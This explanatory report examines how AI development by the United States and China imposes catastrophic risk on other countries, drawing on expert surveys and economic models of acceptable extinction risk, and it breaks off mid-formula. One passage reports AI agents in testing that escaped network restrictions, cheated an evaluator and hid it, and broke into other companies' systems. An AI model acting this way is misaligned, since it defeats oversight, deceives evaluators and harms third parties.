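# How a few countries' AI development exposes the whole world to catastrophe

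## Who builds frontier AI and who is exposed to its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's systems write software, reason about science and increasingly work as "agents" that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. A handful of private companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. Those companies, and the two governments that could restrain them, decide how fast the systems improve and how much testing comes first. If a system goes wrong badly enough, the harm may reach people in every country, most of whom have no part in those decisions. In this report, "frontier countries" means the United States and China, and "non-frontier countries" means all others, rich or poor. "Catastrophe" means human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or an event that kills a large share of humanity.

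The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, in 2025. The panel's first report (2026) gives each country's number of notable new models and its share of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. The Next Web (2026) reported private investment in the two frontier countries. The table compares these figures with population.

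| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion (83%) | $12.4 billion (4%) | about $46 billion (13%) |
| Population | about 4% | about 17% | about 79% |

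Lists of notable models differ because they depend on judgment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used Epoch AI's hand-picked list as of February 2026, has 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. Computing power looks more concentrated by owner than by location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 and five American companies owned over 70%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. The American lead is also growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, put the American share of computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

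The investment row is least reliable for China because it omits the large sums that flow through government guidance funds, as Quartz pointed out. Quartz also reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points. So China is at the frontier despite its small share of chips and private money, and if only the United States slowed down, a capable rival would keep building.

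In both countries, companies make most of the choices. They produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and in Stanford's count OpenAI, Google and Alibaba led with 19, 12 and 11. These firms largely decide what safeguards to use and how dangerous a model may be before they hold it back. The UN panel reported that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Other governments see less, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

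### How harm crosses borders

The worst outcomes that experts discuss could harm people in any country, wherever the AI system was built. One is loss of control, which the UN panel uses to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. An agent running on servers in one country can reach any machine on the internet. If it obtained accounts or computing power abroad, or copied itself there, the country that built it could no longer shut it down alone. A system capable enough to resist everyone's attempts to stop it would take control from people in Lagos and Lima as well as San Francisco.

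A person with bad intentions and enough help from AI could cause an engineered pandemic, even without a runaway system. The panel lists biotechnology among the fields in which AI may let novices do harm that used to require skill. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, and can then neither monitor how the models are used nor withdraw them. The attacker could be anywhere, and travellers would spread the pathogen. Countries with the fewest hospital beds and no vaccine factories would be least able to respond. The panel says the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse in general because it has less capacity to absorb and repair the damage.

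Cyberattacks can also spread across borders because hospitals, banks and power companies around the world run much of the same software. If an AI system finds a flaw in one place, attackers can use it elsewhere. A cyberattack alone would seldom amount to a catastrophe in the sense used here, but it could cut off essential services in countries that had no dealings with the AI's developer, or contribute to a larger disaster.

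In 2026, AI agents being developed by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, caused harm on a small scale outside the company. OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents got round network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models.

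Interpretations of the incident differ. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that talk of uncontrollable agents draws attention away from established company liability. The panel itself grants that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity practices. Both readings lead to much the same conclusion about who bears the risk, because OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the break-in. However, both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the incident provides little evidence of how far such harm would travel.

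### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Nobody can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. There is only expert opinion, and the survey that later papers keep returning to dates from 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. Katja Grace and colleagues put questions to 2,778 AI researchers and varied the wording:

- One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records. The gap between the two figures comes from a minority who gave very high numbers.
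- A version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause drew a median of 10%.
- A version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%, the figure that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes.
- Another question supposed that AI comes to outperform humans at every task, and asked about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports, 38% of respondents gave these at least a 10% chance.

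Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that most were still optimistic overall. A researcher can expect AI to go well and still think there is a realistic one-in-ten chance that it goes very badly.

The newer estimates don't come from comparable samples of researchers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to nearly the same question as the first one above, but that figure mostly reflects who attends such events. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the survey question, with 90% of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These models learned from overlapping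 bodies of human writing, so their answers are far from independent. Prominent individuals disagree far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is at 10 to 25%.

Scepticism about the large figures is reasonable. Well-informed people give estimates that differ by a factor of several thousand, so at least some of the estimates reflect temperament. The people quoted are also not all describing the same event, since some mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment or a looser "catastrophe". A change of wording doubled the median in the 2023 survey. Skill at building AI systems also does not obviously make anyone good at forecasting their effects on the world. These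 are reasons not to rely on any single figure, and they apply equally to confidence in a figure near zero. A median of 5% among researchers who mostly expected good outcomes is also hard to attribute to a few alarmists.

The UN panel has declined to give a number. On 21 September 2026, it published its study of the Hugging Face incident with a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable agents. It is more worried that current training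 methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail against agents that understand them and can plan around them.

The panel did not predict a disaster, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Bengio had made the same point more bluntly in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

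### Four terms and four views

Much of the argument over who should decide depends on four terms from economics, which can be explained using a block of ten flats. One owner wants to install a cheap gas heater that will save them $1,000 but might burn down the whole block, costing each household $100,000.

The neighbours' possible losses are an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who don't make the decision and that the decider has no reason to count. *Expected welfare* is the average of how well off people would be in each possible outcome, weighted by probability. If money stands in for welfare and *p* is the probability of fire, the heater changes the owner's expected welfare by $1,000 − *p* × $100,000, which is a gain as long as *p* is below 1%. This 1% is the owner's *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of disaster at which a decider would still go ahead. Someone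 deciding for all ten households would weigh the same $1,000 against a loss of $1,000,000, so their risk cutoff would be 0.1%.

In this simple case, the cutoff is the total gain divided by the total loss across everyone the decision-maker counts. Counting more people therefore lowers the cutoff only if they have less to gain, relative to what they could lose, than the owner does. Suppose the heater also warms the nine other households' flats, which is worth $900 to each household. The total gain rises to $9,100 and the cutoff for the whole block rises to 0.91%, almost as high as the owner's.

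A sprinkler system for the building would be a *public good*. It protects every household, nobody can exclude a neighbour from it, and protecting one household doesn't reduce the protection of another. A common problem with public goods is that each household hopes somebody else will pay. A *global public good* benefits the whole world, and a lower risk of AI catastrophe is one. A country that slows its own companies to reduce that risk bears the burden of doing so but shares the benefit with everybody else.

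A hypothetical national planner maximises the expected welfare of one country's people, while a global planner does so for everyone in the world. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 5% probability of extinction means 410 million expected deaths, about 325 million of them outside the frontier countries. At 0.01%, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, there would be 820,000 expected deaths, about 650,000 of them outside those countries. A sceptic may fairly object that 0.01% is a way of saying "very unlikely" and was never meant to be used in such a calculation.

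Some argue that frontier countries accept more risk than the world should, because they collect much of the gain while about four fifths of the people who could die live elsewhere. Others argue that self-interest is enough to restrain these countries, because a catastrophe would kill their own citizens too, and a national planner who valued those lives properly would already refuse all but very small risks. A third view is that non-frontier countries stand to gain so much from growth, medicines and cheap services that they too would find the risk worth sharing. A fourth is that exposed countries have a right to a say whether or not the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

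## The view that frontier countries accept more risk than the world should

In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on why societies spend so little to prevent their own extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argued that people, companies and governments buy too little prevention because whoever pays for it collects only a small part of the benefit. He applied this argument to his two main examples, advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

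Leigh writes this as MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*), where *M* is the effort put into lowering the risk, MSB is the benefit to everyone of a little more effort, and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes that effort. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that saves 8.2 million people who are alive today, about 330,000 of them in that country. The country makes all the effort, but a government that considers only its own citizens counts just one twenty-fifth of the benefit.

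Survival is therefore a global public good, and Leigh expects each country to leave it to others to provide safer laboratories, better AI safeguards and stricter controls on the release of frontier models. Any country can free-ride in this way, and Australia and Kenya can do so as easily as the United States.

Another part of the lecture applies more directly to the frontier countries. Leigh treats the chance of extinction as depending on *A*, the world's stock of dangerous capability, and *D*, its capacity to defend itself. In Leigh's account, firms and states that add to *A* capture much of the gain, as profits or strategic advantage, but "bear only a fraction of the downside". Much of what they spend on *D* helps their rivals and people not yet born. They therefore build capability too fast and defences too slowly.

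Leigh also points out that future people cannot vote, and that voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster. Both problems would make a country careless even if it were the only one in the world, so they don't show that frontier countries impose risk on foreigners. The lecture contains no estimate of how much more risk a frontier country would accept than the world should, which would require a model of what each side stands to gain and lose.

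### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Much of the later work starts from this model. A journal published the final version of the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

The model starts from the value of a year of life to someone who consumes an amount *c*, where today's average American consumption counts as 1:

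*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

Economists call *u* utility and γ (gamma) risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The constant *ū* stands for the value of being alive at all. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, and with γ above 1 the rest of the formula is always negative, so without *ū* everyone in the model would be better off dead.

Jones chooses *ū* to match what Americans will pay for safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. If γ is 2, *ū* has to be 7 and the formula becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. Today's average consumption then gives a utility of 6 a year. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but utility can never exceed 7, so growth cannot make a year of life more than one sixth better. If γ is 1 (log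 utility), the formula is *u* = 6 + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.7, without limit.

In the simpler of Jones's two versions, a society chooses how many years to run an AI system that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because from then on a 1% risk of death outweighs 10% growth. With log utility, that takes 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer (γ = 2), the society stops after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never switch the system on, even with log utility. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off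 works.

In the fuller version, society decides once, at the start, whether to use AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, unless an immediate catastrophe kills everyone. Each future year counts 2% less than the one before, partly because people are impatient and partly because they may die of something else. With γ at 2, adding up all future years gives total welfare per person of

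*W* = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*)

where *g* is the growth rate. The first term is what people would have if every year reached the ceiling of 7. The second is how far they fall short of it, and faster growth shrinks the shortfall sooner. Without AI, *W* is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

If the chance of extinction is δ (delta), AI is worth (1 − δ) × 341.7 on average, because the dead score nothing. Society should use AI if that comes to more than 325. The two sides are equal at the risk cutoff:

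cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

The next table gives Jones's published cutoffs. The last column supposes that AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, which economists call a singularity.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI brings a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
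| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly worth more risk than 10% growth, because people's well-being is already near its maximum. With γ at exactly 1, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds that unappealing and points out that a large economic literature uses values above 1. Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk further. In one calculation, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoffs rise steeply if AI also makes people live longer, which matters most to the argument that other countries share the gains.

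### Why foreign deaths drop out of a national decision

Jones multiplies both sides of the comparison by the number of people, *N*. Society compares (1 − δ) × *N* × 341.7 with *N* × 325, and *N* cancels. A larger population has more lives to lose, but also proportionally more people to enjoy the growth.

Jones modeled a single society facing human extinction. The algebra is the same if *N* is the population of one country and the planner counts nobody else. A national planner with 5 million citizens and another with 1.4 billion would both stop at a 4.9% risk. Their limit would be the same whether the catastrophe killed only their own citizens or everyone on Earth, because the calculation leaves out foreign deaths.

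However, this cancelling also limits the externality argument. If AI raised growth to 10% in every country, a global planner would multiply both sides by 8.2 billion, cancel, and arrive at the same 4.9%. Counting foreign deaths makes the planner more cautious than a frontier country only if foreigners gain less, relative to what they could lose, than the frontier country's own people do.

### Dividing the world into two groups

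The following numbers are this report's calculations, not Jones's. The calculations use his parameters, with γ at 2, and divide the world's population into the frontier countries, with 21%, and everyone else, with 79%. They assume that everyone starts with the same income and that a catastrophe kills everyone.

If AI raises growth to 10% in the frontier countries and leaves it at 2% elsewhere, welfare per person rises from 325 to 341.7 in the frontier countries and stays at 325 elsewhere. The world average rises only to 328.5, so the global planner has a much smaller gain to weigh against the risk. If some growth spills over and lifts the rate elsewhere to 3%, welfare per person there reaches 350 − 1/0.05 = 330. The table shows the calculations for these cases and two others. In one, only one country, with 4% of the world's people, gains. In the other, utility is logarithmic, and welfare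 per person is 350 without AI and 550 with it.

| Planner | Average welfare if AI works | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier country | 341.7 | 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% |
| Country with no gain | 325 | 1 − 325/325 = 0 |
| World, growth elsewhere stays at 2% | 0.21 × 341.7 + 0.79 × 325 = 328.5 | 1 − 325/328.5 = 1.1% |
| World, growth elsewhere rises to 3% | 0.21 × 341.7 + 0.79 × 330 = 332.45 | 1 − 325/332.45 = 2.2% |
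| World, one country with 4% of people gains alone | 0.04 × 341.7 + 0.96 × 325 = 325.67 | 1 − 325/325.67 = 0.2% |
| Frontier country, log utility | 550 | 1 − 350/550 = 36% |
| World, log utility, growth elsewhere stays at 2% | 0.21 × 550 + 0.79 × 350 = 392 | 1 − 350/392 = 11% |

When the gains are small compared with the value of staying alive, the global cutoff is roughly the national cutoff multiplied by the share of the world's people who gain. It therefore falls from 4.9% to about a fifth of that when 21% of people gain, and to about a twenty-fifth when 4% do. If spillovers add just one percentage point of growth for the other 79%, the global planner would accept twice as much risk, and a planner for one of their countries would accept a 1.5% risk instead of none.

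With no spillovers, both planners would go ahead if the risk were below 1.1% and refuse if it were above 4.9%, so they disagree only between those figures. At a risk of 3%, the expected welfare of someone in a frontier country is 0.97 × 341.7 = 331.4, which is 6.4 more than without AI, so a planner who cared only about the frontier countries would go ahead. For someone elsewhere, expected welfare is 0.97 × 325 = 315.3, a loss of about 9.8. The world average falls from 325 to 318.6. A 3% risk of extinction also means 246 million expected deaths, about 194 million of them in countries that would gain nothing.

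The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, just above the national cutoff. That question also covered permanent disempowerment, which this model would have to treat as equivalent to death. Still, if the risk is 5% and γ is 2, the externality alone cannot explain why a frontier country would continue development, because its own national planner would refuse too. Its leaders must think the risk is lower, give extra consumption more weight than it has in the model, or be pursuing something other than their citizens' expected welfare.

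It is unclear how far the gains would spread. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes how the 4% case might arise. If growth keeps accelerating after AI matches human abilities, a country with an early lead could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. The post takes seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, models countries that are slow to adopt transformative AI. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without it, though this could still be a substantial gain if AI raises incomes enough.

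The assumption of equal starting incomes is false, and poverty raises the cutoffs. The figures isolate the effect of unequal gains and are not forecasts of what any real country would accept.

### How much depends on attitudes to risk

The ratio between the national and global cutoffs is fairly stable, but the cutoffs themselves vary widely with γ. With γ at 3, the frontier country's cutoff is 1.9% and the global planner's is about 0.4%. With log utility, they are 36% and 11%, so a global planner with log utility would accept more than twice as much risk as a selfish national planner with a γ of 2.

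Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the same conclusion about γ by a different route. They imagine one benevolent planner choosing for all of humanity between a world that grows by 1.75% a year and a world that AI systems run, growing by 5% to 40% a year. In the simplest of their scenarios, misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, kills everyone immediately with some probability. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner's cutoffs are:

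- 45% with log utility
- 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 (their text prints this as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a probability)
- about 0.001%, or one in 87,000, with risk aversion of 2

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how long humanity would have to survive to make AI worthwhile if extinction were certain to follow. With the same growth and discount rates, humanity would have to survive for 42 years under log utility and 196 years under risk aversion of 1.5. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, and that a planner who could not remove the risk might prefer not to build such systems.

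Growiec and Prettner's lowest cutoffs are thousands of times smaller than Jones's, which seems strange for two models with the same kind of utility function. The gap arises because the models differ on the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, that level is one seventh of today's consumption. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence and do not tie the scale to what people pay for safety. Their cutoffs at three levels of risk aversion all imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That looks more like yearly consumption in dollars than a multiple of what a person needs to stay alive. Someone that far above subsistence already has nearly the maximum possible utility, so growth is worth almost nothing to them. If today's consumption were seven times the minimum, as in Jones's model, their cutoff of 0.001% would be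 about 8%.

So the smallest figures deserve little weight. The finding that the answer depends on whether γ is above 1 is much more reliable, because both models produce it.

Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, rather than a benevolent planner. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may make them feel they have no choice. If the leaders have log utility while their citizens have a γ of 2, then in Jones's model the leaders would accept a 36% risk and the citizens only 4.9%. That sevenfold gap is wider than the one between the national and global planners. On this account, Americans and Chinese people are also living with risks they would refuse if asked, and a government that served its own citizens properly would remove much of the excess risk to foreigners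 as well.

### Waiting, spending on safety and disagreeing about the odds

In the fuller version of Jones's model, society either uses AI now or never does. Jones says this leaves out important choices, such as spending money on making AI safer or waiting until the risk has fallen as far as it can. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones adds that many people regard the chance of extinction as worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

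*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an unofficial extension on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds to the simpler version the possibility that the economy can also grow without AI. Society should then run the system for less time. In the case that changes most, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The extension also tests a six-month pause that lowers a yearly extinction risk of 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for a planner who expects 30% growth from AI. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and even then the planner must either care a lot about the future or get the larger reduction in risk. The best result raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and the losses from pausing are around 0.4%.

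However, that planner expects everyone to share in the growth. The case for waiting changes if most people gain nothing from AI. Suppose, for the same two groups, that the risk is now 1%, low enough for both the frontier country and the global planner to go ahead. People in the frontier country would lose some of their extra growth by waiting a year, so their planner would wait only if the delay brought the risk down to about 0.82%. The global planner would wait if it brought the risk down to 0.976%. The frontier country therefore needs a fall in risk about seven times as large to justify the same delay. The externality remains when planners have the option to wait, and it then arises even at risks low enough that both planners agree to build.

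Spending on safety raises the public-good problem again. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that a country is usually justified in spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety, counting only the benefits to itself.

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe is a more serious problem for the whole approach. The model assumes that every planner knows the same probability, but nobody knows it. The national and global cutoffs differ by a factor of less than five, while prominent experts' estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% is lower than every cutoff in the two-group table except the zero, so if he is right, the global planner would go ahead even if a single country took all the gains. Yoshua Bengio's 20% would stop both planners when γ is 2. The planners would disagree only with log utility,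 where 20% falls between the global cutoff of 11% and the national cutoff of 36%. For many pairs of estimates, then, the decision depends more on which estimate is right than on whose deaths a government counts.

The two problems can also make each other worse. If several countries or companies can each go ahead without the others' consent, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk will tend to decide for everyone. Its estimate may be the lowest only because it has made the biggest mistake. People in non-frontier countries then bear the consequences of an error their own governments didn't make.

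### Published models with more than one country

Most work in this field assumes a single benevolent planner, as Currie notes in a bachelor's thesis that adds a race to Jones's model. Models with separate countries mainly describe the countries in the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading power and a follower, and takes as given what each would gain or lose. Simply having frontier countries accept less risk may not protect the world, because in this model a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises the world's chance of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but it gives the follower time to catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

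*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a second paper by the same economist (Gan, 2026), applies the externality argument to companies. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. Rivalry for the commercial prize also pushes the labs to go faster. On average, this rivalry accounts for 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in one, and 44% if the chance is 25%. The paper's coordinated pace is the one that is best for the labs as a group. It leaves out customers' gains and everyone else's losses, so even a perfect agreement among the companies might not give the world the level of risk it would choose.

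Other race models also put the danger on the competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), the competitors are firms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every racer bears the same risk, which the paper contrasts with the usual externality, where outsiders bear all of it. The 79% of people who live outside the frontier countries are closer to those outsiders, except that the people who impose the risk on them could die too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines how far that shared danger would restrain a frontier country. In its model, each racing country has a level of risk above which its best response is to pause.

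## The view that a country's own interest is restraint enough

A catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the citizens of the country that caused it, so a selfish government that understood the risk would already be spending heavily on safety or would have stopped building AI. Jones's growth model gives this view some support, because with risk aversion set to 2, its national planner would refuse a risk as high as the median estimate in the 2023 survey. On this view, borders are not the main problem, because a government that takes larger risks also fails its own citizens.

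### What a selfish government would spend

Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

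The argument depends more on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount of money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. American agencies use about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over ten or twenty years, that is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

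That would be the right budget only if money could remove the whole risk. Jones's model therefore includes how much safety each dollar buys:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The last term, η (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for *v*, which multiply to 1.8%. So spending nearly 2% of GDP on safety would be justified even if the spending were rather ineffective.

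The full calculation gives much larger numbers. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. These results give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline spending to 29.5% of GDP.

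Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different combinations, varying the risk from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs justified spending at least 1%, but 33% justified spending nothing, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The best budget would also be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. A selfish government that shared Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk would see no need to act.

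Jones's figures also describe a country the size of the United States. The reduction in risk depends on the total amount spent, so a smaller country that spends the same share of its income on safety reduces the risk by less. By Jones's rule of thumb for when any spending is worthwhile, a country with less than about a third of American GDP should spend nothing on its own, even in the baseline case. Self-interest could lead the United States and perhaps China to spend on safety, while almost every other country would free-ride, as Leigh predicted.

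Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, get a similar result from American agencies' ordinary cost-benefit rules. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, those lives are worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

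The 0.1-percentage-point figure is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying the package would probably prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion would go to AI. At the same cautious values, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about one in 65,000.

The calculation also assumes that Americans are as likely to die as anyone else. If they were half as likely, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail the test under these cautious assumptions. A country with good hospitals and its own vaccine factories might reasonably expect to do better than average in a pandemic. Self-interest restrains a country less when a catastrophe would mostly kill people elsewhere.

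### The gap that self-interest leaves

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. Among 340 million Americans, that avoids 34,000 expected deaths, worth $340 billion at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Among all 8.2 billion people, it avoids 820,000 expected deaths, worth $8.2 trillion if everyone's life counts at the American value, though VSLs in poorer countries are usually lower.

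A selfish American government should pay up to $340 billion for this measure, which is more than 1% of a year's GDP. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the government would refuse, even though the world would gain about eight dollars for every dollar spent. Shulman and Thornley give a similar example of a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Self-interest therefore justifies a very large effort, but one well short of what a global planner would make.

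The gap between what a country would spend on safety in its own interest and what a global planner would spend may matter less than its size suggests. Shulman and Thornley argue that safety spending has steeply diminishing returns, because the best measures are cheap and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. If so, the expensive measures that only a global planner would fund might add little. This seems plausible for research and monitoring. It is less convincing for a long pause in development, which could remove much more risk but would cost a frontier country a great deal.

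Defenders of the view can also point out that governments do far less than their own self-interest would justify. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing an estimate for 2020. Jones's model usually supports spending 1% of GDP for the United States alone, which is about $290 billion, or roughly 3,000 times as much. By comparison, counting everyone in the world instead of only Americans multiplies the benefits by 24. These ratios measure different things, and the spending figure is old, but even a hundredfold increase since then would bring spending to only about a thirtieth of the amount the model supports.

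The appeal to national self-interest is the best argument for treating borders as a secondary problem, but it doesn't show that governments will correct their neglect of catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley note that a person who campaigns for a safer world bears a large part of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit, so the public-good problem between countries also exists within each one.

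### When a rival is building too

In both of these spending arguments, a government decides alone, but a frontier country that slows down may lose its lead to a rival. Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can move faster by skimping on safety. In this model, a disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress.

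In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues ask when two selfish states would hold back. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically useful thinking, and pausing to make it safe. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, which here covers outcomes from permanent loss of control to extinction. If the winner has paused, there is none. Each state's payoff is:

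- 1 if it wins safely
- 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- −*C* if there is a catastrophe, whichever state causes it

Racing against a state that has paused improves the chance of winning. Pausing is the best reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races when

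*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1

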